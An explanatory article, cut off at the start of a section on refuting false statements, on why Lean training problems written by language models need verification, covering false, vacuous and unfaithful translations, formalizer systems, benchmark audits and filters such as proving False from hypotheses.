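# Why formal mathematics problems written by language models need costly verification

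## Formal problems and why provers are trained on machine-written ones

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle are programs that automatically check mathematical proofs. Both the proofs and the statements they prove are written in a formal language. In recent years researchers have trained language models to write these proofs. A model or program that searches for proofs of formal statements is called a prover, and training one takes a great many problems. People have written thousands of competition-style problems in Lean, while language models have written millions, mostly by translating ordinary mathematical text into the formal language, which researchers call autoformalization. The translations go wrong in several ways, and a proof assistant catches only some of these errors.

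To prove a theorem in the proof assistant Lean, a user imports definitions and earlier theorems from a library, states the new theorem, and writes a proof, usually with tactics, which are small programs that fill in proof steps. The main library, Mathlib, holds about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors. By contrast, LaTeX typesets a formula without checking it, and Mathematica computes answers without building proofs, as Rothgang notes in *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026). Lean is not itself an AI system, though people build AI systems on top of it.

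Lean is a large program, but trust in its verdicts rests on a small core, the kernel, which checks every logical step of a proof, whether a person, a tactic or a language model produced it. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a certificate relative to the formal statement and its assumptions. Kernels do have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe one, fixed that July, through which a malicious program could get a proof of any theorem accepted. Cautious users therefore run important proofs through several independently written kernels. Even a perfect kernel, however, would only establish that a theorem has a valid proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the same reference, treats what the theorem means as a separate question, which Lean does not answer.

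### Reading a formal statement

The following theorem comes from Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor's *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, with the letters changed. In ordinary notation, it is the inequality $\sqrt{xy} \le \frac{x+y}{2}$ for nonnegative real numbers $x$ and $y$.

```lean
theorem sqrt_le_mean (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
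  sorry
```

The word `theorem` opens the declaration, and `sqrt_le_mean` is a label with no effect on the meaning. `(x y : ℝ)` introduces two real numbers. `(hx : 0 ≤ x)` introduces the hypothesis that x is at least 0 and names it `hx` so the proof can refer to it; `hy` does the same for y. The colon at the end of the first line separates the hypotheses from the conclusion, which is the inequality. Everything after `:=` is the proof. `by` starts a proof by tactics, and `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the declaration with a warning and records `sorry` as an extra axiom, so anyone who lists the theorem's axioms can see that the proof is missing.

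A training problem for a prover usually looks just like this. The prover's job is to replace `sorry` with something the kernel accepts.

A statement compiles when Lean can parse it, find every name in it, and fit the types together, whether or not the statement is true. The example still compiles without its two hypotheses, but x = y = −1 is then allowed, and the inequality becomes 1 ≤ −1. A statement's name doesn't guarantee what it means either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it is a different statement.

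The best short example of the problem is by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a definition that looks very much like it. In substance:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
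```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, `∀` means "for all", `ℕ` is the natural numbers and the arrow means "implies". Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the claim fails for a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, since 0 + 0 = 0. It also fails for a = 0 and b = c = 1. The famous theorem is true, but this version is false because it allows zero, which is the only difference between them. Lean still compiles the statement, but will reject every attempted proof. Adding the hypotheses that a, b and c are positive fixes it.

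Language models make this mistake unprompted. Biyani, Kirtania and colleagues (2025), in *IndiMathBench*, translated 312 Indian olympiad problems into Lean with the help of a dozen models. One problem asks for a proof that if a function f on the positive integers satisfies f(mn) = f(m)f(n), and m + n always divides f(m) + f(n), then f(n) = $n^k$ for some fixed odd k. Several models wrote `ℕ`, which includes 0 in Lean, where the problem needs positive integers. The compiler accepts this, but it makes the statement false. Biyani and colleagues trace the error to the case m = n = 0. A simpler counterexample is the function that equals 0 everywhere, which satisfies both conditions but is not a power of n.

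A Lean expert immediately finds the mistake in two lines like Buzzard's, but longer statements are harder to check. Buzzard mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib.

### How a candidate problem fails

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) sets three requirements for a translated statement: it must compile, it must leave the proof out, and it must express the same mathematical claim as the original. A machine can check the first two. The third is hard even to define as an automatic test, because one textbook sentence can have several faithful Lean versions, with no official version to compare against.

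A candidate that compiles can still be false, like the Fermat statement. It can be vacuous, meaning its hypotheses can never all hold at once. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can prove any conclusion from such hypotheses. Or it can be unfaithful, meaning it states a different problem from the original.

| Candidate | Compiles? | Can a sound kernel accept a proof? | What the proof would establish |
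|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-formed | No | No | Nothing |
| False | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Vacuous | Yes | Yes, often a very short one | Only that the hypotheses contradict each other |
| True but unfaithful | Yes | Yes | A different theorem |

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that published test sets contain all the kinds of error that compile. An early version of one problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, had to express that a number N was the smallest period of a sequence. It assumed that no smaller number was a period, but the formal definition of "period" made that assumption refutable in one step. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, and any conclusion could be proved from them. Another translation kept an inequality but dropped the instruction to determine when equality occurs, which left a true statement that is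 easier to prove than the original.

The categories overlap. Buzzard's statement is false *because* it is unfaithful. It can also happen that the source is at fault. A problem in ProverBench, another of the audited sets, gives the integer solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ by the formula $x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$, where u stands for y − 2x. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into $u^2 - 3x^2 = 1$, so the correct formula is $u + x\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$, with x and u the other way round. A perfectly faithful translation of that problem would be a false theorem. (The actual translation also forgets to say what u is.)

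A training problem is unsound if its formal statement is false, vacuous or unfaithful to the English it is meant to express. Any proof that a correct kernel accepts is still valid, even if the problem is unsound. One can look for falsehood and vacuity inside the proof assistant, because they are properties of the formal statement alone. Faithfulness also depends on the English text, which the kernel does not receive.

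### Why there are too few hand-written problems

Writing formal statements by hand is slow. In a timing study by Biyani and colleagues, a Lean expert needed about 14 minutes per olympiad problem without ready-made candidate translations. They give comparable figures of 10 minutes for miniF2F and 25 for PutnamBench, two standard test sets of competition problems. The study timed one person on twelve problems, so the result is only a rough guide, but nothing about the job suggests it could be done ten times faster.

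The resulting collections are small. miniF2F has 488 problems, the undergraduate set ProofNet has 371, PutnamBench has 672 and IndiMathBench has 312. AutoformBench, published in November 2026, has 341, each written by an expert with at least PhD-level training and reviewed by another. These five well-known sets total 2,184 problems. Systems can also exhaust a set by solving every problem in it. The leaderboard data in *Numina Fuse* (2026) list five systems that had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems by September 2026. Handwritten problems can also contain errors. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) cites corrections to 118 of the 371 ProofNet problems, nearly a third, and to at least 58 in PutnamBench.

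Mathlib is far bigger, and its theorems come with proofs. But it is a poor source of exercises because it consists of general facts for use in other proofs and contains very few competition-style problems. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) further trained their model on proofs it had found for Mathlib theorems. Its success rate with one attempt per problem rose from 46.7% to 56.3% on unseen Mathlib theorems, but only from 28.4% to 28.5% on miniF2F. Longer training on Mathlib did eventually help with the competition problems too.

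### How training on checked proofs creates demand for statements

The same paper brought expert iteration to formal mathematics, and this method is the main reason provers need so many statements. In each round, a prover attempts every statement in a collection, the proof assistant checks the attempts, and the developers train a new prover on the proofs that passed. The new prover then attempts the collection again and proves some statements that the previous one failed to prove, which adds training data for the next round.

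Someone has to supply the statements for this training, even though no human has to write the proofs. Polu and colleagues compare it with programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves. Such a program always has an opponent of its own strength, whereas a prover has only a list of theorems, and if the next one is much too hard, nothing in the setup produces an easier one to practise on first. They therefore used a collection of statements of varied difficulty, so that some would always be just within the prover's reach. They assembled part of the collection by hand and suggested that machine translation from informal mathematics might one day produce such statements.

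In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) started with about 928,000 problems in ordinary language and used two trained translation models to turn them into 1.64 million Lean statements. At 14 minutes each, a human would have needed roughly 190 working years to write that many. The researchers added 140,000 statements from an existing collection and ran the loop for eight rounds. In the first round, an older prover wrote 16 candidate proofs for every statement, and Lean checked them. The researchers kept one correct proof for each solved statement and trained the next prover on those proofs. By the end, they had proofs for more than 800,000 of the translated statements, and their prover solved 57.6% of miniF2F within 32 attempts per problem, compared with 50.0% for the best earlier model of its type.

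A collection's usefulness depends on how hard its theorems are for the prover, not only on its size. The prover learns little from a theorem it always solves, and has no proof to learn from if it never solves the theorem. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) therefore adjusts how often it draws each theorem from a machine-translated collection during training. After some initial attempts, it picks a theorem less often if the prover keeps solving it, if the prover has never solved it, or if a one-step proof already exists. The useful problems are at the edge of the prover's ability, and that edge moves as the prover improves, so training keeps needing new ones. False statements are a problem here because the record of attempts does not distinguish them from true statements that are still too hard.

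### The complaint against machine-written problems

Not everyone thinks that translation by language model is a good way to get these problems. Quesnel and Sileo (2025), in *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, make five objections to it:

1. It relies on "the very models it seeks to improve".
2. It ties the work to the complicated syntax of one proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle.
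3. Language models give no guarantee of sound output, so every batch has to go through a computationally expensive cycle of generating and then verifying.
4. It suffers from "the high cost of rejection sampling due to frequent invalid proposals". Rejection sampling means generating many candidates and keeping only those that pass the checks.
5. Models that learned from human text favour familiar structures over more "exotic" ones.

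Quesnel and Sileo assert these points without measuring them. They raise the objections in a survey of related work to argue for their own generator, which derives theorems from axioms by logical deduction without a language model. Their experiments test three sizes of GPT-5 on reasoning tasks made by that generator. Quesnel and Sileo report no rejection rate for translated problems, no cost per accepted problem, and no comparison of variety between the two methods.

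The objections also differ in kind. The dependence on syntax is true almost by definition, since a Lean problem has to be written in Lean, but how much it matters is still open. The circularity is looser than the wording suggests, because the translators and the prover in Goedel-Prover were built from different base models. Other researchers can measure rejection, cost and familiarity, and some have. The list omits the need to check that a formal statement is faithful to the original problem. Quesnel and Sileo name the proof assistant as the verifier, but a proof assistant accepts any well-formed statement, including a true one that has little to do with the original problem. If faithfulness matters, a person or another system has to check it, so the objection about cost is, if anything, too mild.

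## Translating problems into Lean or Isabelle with a language model

Researchers call a language model used for autoformalization a formalizer. To make training problems, it only has to write the statement, because a prover will look for the proof later. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) distinguishes this task from full autoformalization, in which a model writes both the statement and its proof.

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), by Yuhuai Wu, Albert Jiang and colleagues, found that general-purpose language models could translate 25.3% of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle/HOL, the main version of Isabelle. The models were Google's PaLM and Codex, which OpenAI built for writing computer code. According to a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, these models already had some ability to translate, and the researchers' task was to prompt them the right way. The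 post puts the number of problems at about 4,000. The result was surprising because models had so little formal mathematics to learn from. The Archive of Formal Proofs, one of the largest formal libraries, took up only 180 MB. The researchers then improved an existing prover by training it on the translations, although about three in four were flawed.

### Choosing problems and turning questions into claims

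Many formalizer projects start from NuminaMath-1.5, a public collection of about 896,000 problems in ordinary language. In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept only 256,000 of them. They dropped incomplete and multi-part problems, and everything in geometry and combinatorics, which current models formalize badly. They kept proof problems, and also calculation problems whose answers consisted only of numbers, commas and parentheses. These rules make the translations more reliable but exclude two whole fields before translation begins.

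Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MathForm*, also used theorems and exercises from textbooks. But *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) points out that textbook definitions often omit edge cases and rely on unstated conventions. When its researchers added the missing cases and hypotheses beforehand, models wrote substantially better formal definitions.

A theorem has to assert something, but most competition problems ask for something. If the answer is known, a simple edit is enough: Wu and colleagues put the words "Show that it is" before the answer and append both to the problem. In one of their examples, Victoria needs at least 550 donuts, which come in dozens at $7.49 a dozen, and wants to pay as little as possible. The answer is $344.54, the price of 46 dozen. Their model wrote, in substance:

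```lean
theorem donuts :
    IsLeast {p : ℝ | ∃ n : ℕ, p = n * 7.49 ∧ 12 * n ≥ 550} 344.54 := by
  sorry
```

The braces define the set of prices p for n dozen donuts, where 12n ≥ 550, and `IsLeast` means that 344.54 is the smallest price in the set. An earlier model, Kimina-Autoformalizer, let n be the number of donuts but still priced each donut at $7.49. At that rate Victoria would pay $4,134.48.

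Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, describe three ways to formalize a question. For "find x such that x + 5 = 0", they are:

```lean
theorem with_answer : (-5 : ℤ) + 5 = 0 := by sorry

def answer : ℤ := sorry
theorem with_placeholder : answer + 5 = 0 := by sorry

theorem with_existence : ∃ x : ℤ, x + 5 = 0 := by sorry
```

Writing the answer into the theorem gives a prover a clear target, but someone has to know the answer, and the problem becomes easier than it was for the contestants. Macbeth (2025) calls this "easy mode" in lecture slides about a 1962 olympiad problem, which miniF2F also misstates. A placeholder leaves the answer for the prover to find, but the prover must then edit a definition as well as write a proof, and most provers are only allowed to write proofs.

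An existence claim, written with `∃`, can be stated without the answer, which the prover must then find. But some questions become trivial in this form. Suppose the problem is to determine all real x with $x^2 - 4 = 0$, and the formal version claims that a set containing exactly the solutions exists. A prover can give "the set of all x with $x^2 - 4 = 0$", and Lean will accept it, even though it doesn't identify the solutions as 2 and −2. Hirtz and colleagues suggest asking for a list instead of a set. This prevents the trivial answer, but only works when there are finitely many solutions.

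### Guessed answers

When a problem comes without its answer, formalizers tend to make one up. Hirtz and colleagues tested this by giving models 300 problems, without solutions, from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection in which almost every problem asks for a value or an example. A general-purpose model that translated each problem in one step, then revised its work using feedback on both compilation and meaning, wrote an answer into 70.9% of its statements. Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained specifically for translation, did so in 56.2%. Among the answers in statements that compiled, 48.5% of the general-purpose model's and 70.7% of Goedel's contradicted the official solutions. A wrong answer usually makes the formal statement false, even when the original problem is sound.

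Telling the one-step translator not to solve the problem barely lowered the rate of leaked answers, which was still 63.0%. Sage, the system that Hirtz and colleagues built, uses the same model for four separate steps. The model restates the question as a claim without solving it, lists the definitions, hypotheses and goal, writes the Lean, and tidies the file. If the problem is to find n with $4^n = 64^2$, the claim becomes `∃! n, 4 ^ n = 64 ^ 2`, where `∃!` means "there is exactly one". Given a worked solution, Sage instead writes that if $4^n = 64^2$ then n = 6. Without solutions, the rate fell to 2.7%.

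The usual measure of success does not show this improvement. Researchers typically have a language model judge whether each formal statement matches the original text. On the first attempt, 50.3% of Sage's statements compiled and satisfied an independent judge, compared with 55.3% for the one-step translator. If statements with leaked answers don't count, the figures are 48.7% and 18.0%. Excluding them all favors Sage, because about half the guessed answers were right, and a true theorem that contains its answer can still be used for training. But someone has to solve the problem to know which guesses are right.

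### Finding definitions, sampling and repairing

A formalizer has to use the names defined in Mathlib. One of MathForm's test problems mentions the quotient field of a ring, which is named `FractionRing` in Mathlib. Three larger formalizers used names such as `Frac` and `QuotField`, which don't exist there, so their statements failed to compile. The pipeline that produced MathForm's training data therefore searches the library first. One model writes a few queries for a Lean search engine, and the formalizer receives the top two results for each query.

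Library search alone improves results only slightly. Pu and colleagues compared several versions of their pipeline on FATE, a set of abstract algebra problems at three levels of difficulty. A single attempt without help gave a faithful statement for 26.4% of problems, compared with 29.0% when library search was added. Three independent attempts without search reached 41.1%, and the full pipeline, with search and up to three rounds of repair, reached 48.0%.

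Developers who sample many candidate translations need a way to choose among them. For StepFun-Formalizer, Wu and colleagues had Kimina-Autoformalizer write 16 statements per problem and discarded those that didn't compile. They grouped the remaining statements that Lean could automatically prove equivalent, then took one from the largest group. This vote raised Kimina's score on FormalMATH-Lite, a test set of 425 problems, from 35.1% to 45.9%. It can't help when most candidates share the same mistake.

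The alternative is to repair failed candidates. Pu and colleagues do this by sending compiler errors and a judge's criticism back to the formalizer. Of the pairs they kept, 69% passed in the first round, 20% in the second and 11% in the third. In one example, a problem assumes that a subgroup K is normal in a larger subgroup H of a group G. The first version compiled but used Mathlib's `K.Normal`, which means that K is normal in all of G, a stronger assumption. The judge flagged this, the pipeline looked up the definition, and the next version had the right condition.

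*Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete transcript of a translation and its repairs. The problem is about a ladies' club with 100 members, each of whom has had tea with exactly 56 others. The 50 Board members have all had tea with one another. The task is to prove that the club can be split into two groups so that, within each group, everyone has had tea with everyone else.

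The formalizer represented the club as a graph, with a point for each member and a line between any two who have had tea together. In its first draft it abbreviated "for all u and v in S" to `∀ u v ∈ S`, which Lean rejected because it expected a comma before the `∈`. The formalizer wrote out the two quantifiers separately, and the statement compiled. It then called a checking tool that asks two judge models about the meaning, and both accepted the statement. With different names and a slightly different layout, it reads:

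```lean
theorem tea_club (G : SimpleGraph (Fin 100)) [DecidableRel G.Adj]
    (deg : ∀ v, G.degree v = 56)
    (board : ∃ S : Finset (Fin 100), S.card = 50 ∧
      ∀ a ∈ S, ∀ b ∈ S, G.Adj a b) :
    ∃ P Q : Finset (Fin 100), P ∪ Q = Finset.univ ∧ P ∩ Q = ∅ ∧
      (∀ a ∈ P, ∀ b ∈ P, G.Adj a b) ∧
      (∀ a ∈ Q, ∀ b ∈ Q, G.Adj a b) := by
  sorry
```

`Fin 100` is a type with 100 elements, which stand for the members. `G.Adj a b` means that a and b have had tea together, and `G.degree v` counts the members who have had tea with v. A `Finset` is a finite set, and `S.card` is its size. The part in square brackets is a technical assumption that lets Lean count. The conclusion is that two sets P and Q cover the whole club, do not overlap, and each have the required property.

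Guo and colleagues present this as a correct translation, but it is vacuous. The `board` hypothesis allows a and b to be the same person, so it requires every Board member to have had tea with herself. This is impossible because a `SimpleGraph` in Mathlib never joins a point to itself. A prover can finish the proof in a couple of lines by applying the hypothesis with the same Board member as both a and b.

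Inserting `a ≠ b →` before each `G.Adj a b` makes the theorem true. To prove it, note that each Board member has had tea with 49 colleagues and so with 7 outsiders, which gives 350 pairs of a Board member and an outsider. Each of the 50 outsiders has only 49 fellow outsiders, so she needs at least 7 partners on the Board. Since 50 × 7 is also 350, each outsider has exactly 7 and must have had tea with every other outsider. The two groups are therefore the Board and everyone else. Goedel-Formalizer-V2's translation of the same problem included `a ≠ b`, but it made the existence of the Board part of the conclusion.

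Fixing compiler errors can also make a translation less faithful, because deleting a hypothesis is an easy way to remove an error. Sage therefore adds a judge's criticism to the compiler's messages. Hirtz and colleagues measured the effect with worked solutions supplied. Compiler feedback alone raised the share of statements that compiled and satisfied an independent judge from 52.7% to 75.0%, and adding the criticism raised it only to 77.3%. According to the judge that wrote the criticism, adding it raised the share from 74.7% to 93.7%. The two judges had agreed closely until one began guiding the repairs, so most of the increase measured by that judge probably comes from fitting statements to it.

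### How formalizers learn

Training a formalizer takes pairs of texts, one in English and one in a formal language, and people have written few of them. One early way to get more was to translate backwards. Wu and colleagues cite work on this by Jiang, Li and Jamnik and by Azerbayev and colleagues, both from 2023. Developers take theorems from a formal library and have a language model describe each one in English. They then train the formalizer to translate the English back into the formal statement. The formal half of each pair is human work that already compiles, so any new mistakes are in the English. But library theorems don't resemble the competition problems that the formalizer will later have to translate.

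Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, can use competition problems directly. Wu and colleagues first trained StepFun-Formalizer on 183,000 pairs that remained after the vote and a further filter. They then trained it on 5,800 pairs whose Lean statements people had written or reviewed. For these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a fixed template to write out the reasoning from the English to the Lean. When they used Claude 4's own reasoning instead, the smaller version of their model fell from 25.1% to 21.8% on ProverBench. Much of Claude 4's reasoning was about solving the problems rather than translating them. The same tendency probably explains many of the guessed answers in Sage's tests.

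Guo and colleagues first trained a formalizer on 24,000 transcripts in which Claude 4 Sonnet translated problems with the help of a compiler and judges. They then used a form of expert iteration, in which the formalizer attempted more problems and was retrained on its own successful transcripts. This raised its score on the combinatorics set CombiBench from 42.4% to 63.9%, according to the judges. Finally, they trained it to prefer transcripts with fewer revisions, which added another 1.5 points.

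Reinforcement learning lets a formalizer try many translations and rewards the good ones. For StepFun-Formalizer, a translation earned the reward only if Lean could automatically prove it equivalent to a reference statement. This tests meaning strictly but needs a reference for every problem, and the researchers had only the same 5,800 references. For MathForm, a translation had to compile and pass a judge's check, so no reference was needed. Pu and colleagues applied this method to 3,000 problems that their pipeline had failed to translate, and the average share of test problems with a faithful translation rose from 66.5% to 72.4%. The reward is only as reliable as the judge, whose verdicts matched those of human experts on 85% of a 200-statement test.

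### Comparing the systems

| System | How it writes a statement | Training | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun-Formalizer-32B | Reasons, then writes once | Distilled pairs and reasoning; reward for provable equivalence | FormalMATH-Lite 40.5%, ProverBench 26.7%, CombiBench 6.9% (one attempt, provable equivalence) |
| Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback, 32B | Calls a compiler and two judges, then revises | Claude transcripts, expert iteration, preference for fewer revisions | FormalMATH-Lite 95%, ProverBench 85%, CombiBench 49% (human experts) |
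| MathForm-8B | Reasons, then writes once | 367,000 pairs from the search-and-repair pipeline; reward for compiling and satisfying a judge | FormalMATH-Lite 95.1%, ProverBench 94.8%, CombiBench 47.0% (best of eight attempts, judge) |
| Sage | Four steps, then repairs | None; uses a general-purpose model | Omni-MATH 73.3%, 175 olympiad problems without an earlier Lean version 87.4% (best of four attempts, judge) |

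The last column can't be used as a ranking, because the tests differ too much. With one attempt per problem, StepFun-Formalizer-32B scored 6.9% on CombiBench by provable equivalence, 18% according to Guo and colleagues' human experts and 25.5% according to their judges. With eight attempts, it scored 46.1% in Guo and colleagues' tests but 32.0% in those of Pu and colleagues. The best-of-eight and best-of-four figures also make a formalizer look better than it is, since they count a problem as solved if any attempt is faithful, and someone still has to pick out the faithful one.

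Comparisons within a single test are more meaningful. Guo and colleagues' experts preferred their system to three earlier formalizers on all three sets, with the biggest gap on CombiBench, where the best of the others reached 22%. Combinatorics remains hard to translate. Within eight attempts, MathForm-8B produced a translation that compiled for 93% of CombiBench problems, but a faithful one for only 47%. Specialized training no longer guarantees the best translations. On the same six test sets, the general-purpose model Qwen3.7-Plus averaged 83.4% for faithfulness, compared with 72.4% for MathForm-8B, although MathForm-8B's translations compiled slightly more often. A small specialized model is still attractive for very large batches because it is cheap to run.

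### Where things stand in late 2026

In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, the mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026) wrote in October that formalizing research papers had gone from "possible" to "easy" in six months. In two to three weeks, Armstrong and collaborators had formalized several major results, including their proofs. One, the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the equations of fluid flow, took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines of Lean. A 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vlad Vicol took about 36 hours.

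Armstrong's setup runs on ordinary $200 subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT. One agent directs up to twelve others. This lead agent maps the proof as a network of statements that depend on one another, then has the most important ones written in Lean and frozen so that no agent can change them. Cheap models write most of the code and get about 80% of it right, and stronger models fix the rest.

Arnal and colleagues report more cautious results in AutoformBench. For each expert-written statement, an agent receives a proof in ordinary language and has to write it in Lean for at most $200. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 281 of the 341 tasks, and 59 were not completed by any model. The tasks come from areas that Mathlib covers only in part, and their difficulty depended less on the field than on how much of the missing theory an agent had to build. Of Astra's successful solutions, 73%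 introduced new definitions, and 94% of the proof code was in supporting material rather than the main proofs. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) likewise describes formalizing a whole theory, with hundreds of definitions that have to fit together, as a largely unsolved problem.

These findings are compatible. Armstrong's agents also had to build missing theory, which helps explain the hundreds of thousands of lines. They worked for days on each theorem under a specialist's direction. Missing definitions are still the main obstacle, but strong models with enough time can often supply them.

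None of this shows that a model can translate a million problems unattended. A research paper has a few main theorems and a very long proof. Lean checks the proof, and an expert can read the main theorems and the definitions behind them. A training set, by contrast, has a huge number of short statements and no one to read them. Guo and colleagues used their formalizer to produce 752,553 statements that compiled and passed the judges. Reading them at one minute each would take a person more than six working years.

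Mistakes are also easier to notice in mathematics where results build on one another. If a lemma has impossible hypotheses, anyone who tries to use it in a later proof will get stuck. Training problems stand alone, so no later proof exposes a vacuous one like the tea-club theorem, and a prover solves it.

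## Rejecting statements that do not compile, contradict themselves or are false

A developer can find the flaw in the tea-club theorem without reading the English problem, by asking a prover to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. This is one of four filters that examine only the formal statement, so a computer can run them on a whole collection. From cheapest to most expensive, they are:

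1. Compile the statement. This removes ill-formed statements but lets false and vacuous ones through.
2. Run static checks, which are small programs that search a compiled statement for risky patterns, such as division by something that might be zero. They catch many slips caused by Lean's arithmetic conventions. They also flag harmless statements, and they miss any mistake that doesn't fit a known pattern.
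3. Try to prove `False` from the hypotheses. The developer keeps the hypotheses, replaces the conclusion with `False`, and gives the result to a prover. A proof shows that the statement is vacuous. This test misses contradictions that the prover can't find.
4. Try to prove the negation of the whole statement. A proof shows that the statement is false. This test misses false statements that the prover can't refute.

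No statement can fail both the test for contradictory hypotheses and the test for falsity. A false statement has a counterexample, a case that satisfies all its hypotheses but not its conclusion, so its hypotheses can't contradict each other. A vacuous statement, whose hypotheses do contradict each other, has no counterexample and so can't be refuted. A developer who runs only one of these tests will therefore miss a whole class of bad problems. Because provers solve vacuous statements, developers also have to try to prove `False` from the hypotheses of solved problems.

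All four filters let through a true statement that differs from the original. A 1981 olympiad problem defines a function f and requires the value of f(4, 1981). Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that its miniF2F version instead requires a proof that $f(4, y+1) = 2^{f(4,y)+3} - 3$. The formula is true and useful for the original problem, but it isn't the answer.

### Lean's arithmetic conventions

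Ordinary mathematics leaves some expressions undefined, such as 2/0. Mathlib gives them a value anyway, so that people can write a/b without first proving that b is not zero. Lean accepts all of these:

```lean
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (1 : ℕ) / 2 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (2 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
example : √(-1 : ℝ) = 0 := Real.sqrt_eq_zero_of_nonpos (by norm_num)
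```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, and division drops the remainder. For real numbers, division by zero and the square root of a negative number both give 0. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) warns that Lean's integral sign also gives 0 if an integral converges only conditionally. For example, the integral of (sin x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2, but a direct translation of that fact into Lean is false.

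These conventions can reverse the relationship to be proved. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents 5,560 Lean problems, one of which compares two sets of numbers. M contains the numbers $a^2 + 1$ and N contains the numbers $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where a and b are positive integers. So M is {2, 5, 10, …}, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, and the task is to prove that M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers. When b is 1, 2 or 3, $b^2$ is smaller than 4b, so the subtraction gives 0 and the whole expression gives 5. The Lean version of N is therefore {5, 10, 17, …}, which is a proper subset of M.

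Division causes the same kind of trouble. One problem in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues asks for the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. With natural-number division in Lean, 1/2 is 0, and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9. The smallest such n is therefore 9, so the statement that it is 5 is false.

A static check for subtraction finds every expression a − b in the natural numbers and tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses, using Lean's automatic tactics. It reports the expression only if the proof attempt fails. Similar checks try to prove that divisors are not zero and that numbers under square roots are not negative. Ammanamanchi and colleagues estimate that the tactics succeed for about 60% of safe expressions and that the other 40% produce false alarms.

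*Reasoning without Gold Standards* gives an example of a harmless subtraction in the statement that 8 divides $n^2 - 1$ for any odd natural number n. The subtraction is exact because n is at least 1, but a checker that can't infer this from n being odd will flag it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models to remove such false alarms. On a labelled sample of 55 warnings, Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83.3% correctly, compared with 68.5% for DeepSeek-V3, which rejected hardly any of them. Gemini's accuracy is high enough to help sort warnings but too low to delete problems automatically.

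Another convention can hide a missing definition. Suppose a problem defines c as the midpoint of an interval, and a formalizer forgets to translate that part:

```lean
example (f : ℝ → ℝ) : f c = 0 := by sorry
```

This statement doesn't declare c. If the option `autoImplicit` is on, Lean adds c as an extra variable without a warning, and the statement covers every real number c. If the option is off, the statement doesn't compile. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning it off so that compilation, the least demanding filter, catches this mistake.

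### Contradictory hypotheses

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek ran an early large project that tested for contradictions. In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected 869,659 school, university and competition problems from the web, mostly in algebra and number theory. A small language model translated them into Lean and then graded the translations from "excellent" to "poor". The researchers dropped everything in the two lowest grades. The grading criteria included depth, innovativeness and relevance to current research. The grading was meant to remove trivial statements and did not test whether the rest were true.

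The researchers then had the same model try to prove `False` from each statement's hypotheses. One rejected translation, with the names changed, was:

```lean
example (t : ℝ)
    (hz : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1 ∧ z ^ 3 = -1 ∧ z ^ 6 = 1)
    (ht : Real.tan t = 2 * √3) : t = 5 * Real.pi / 3 := by
  sorry
```

The hypothesis `hz` requires every complex number z to satisfy three equations. If z = 1, the first equation becomes 1 = −1. The model proved `False` in one line, `simpa using hz 1`, which substitutes 1 for z and simplifies.

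After both filters, 712,073 statements remained. Xin and colleagues don't give the number of translations before filtering, so readers can't calculate the rejection rate from their paper. They report that at least 20% of the statements that passed, or more than 142,000, were still incorrect.

Another of their examples shows how a false statement can pass this test. In the source problem, D is the determinant of a matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2), where a, b and c are not zero, and the task is to prove that $D^2 = 154$. The translation assumed that the determinant equals D for *all* nonzero a, b and c. The test rejected this statement because the determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which varies with a, b and c. Xin and colleagues then propose a corrected version in which a, b and c are fixed nonzero numbers. Its hypotheses are consistent, but the theorem is false, because if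 a, b and c are all 1, then D = 13 and $D^2 = 169$. The source problem is probably missing a condition on a, b and c, which no translation could restore.

### Refuting false statements

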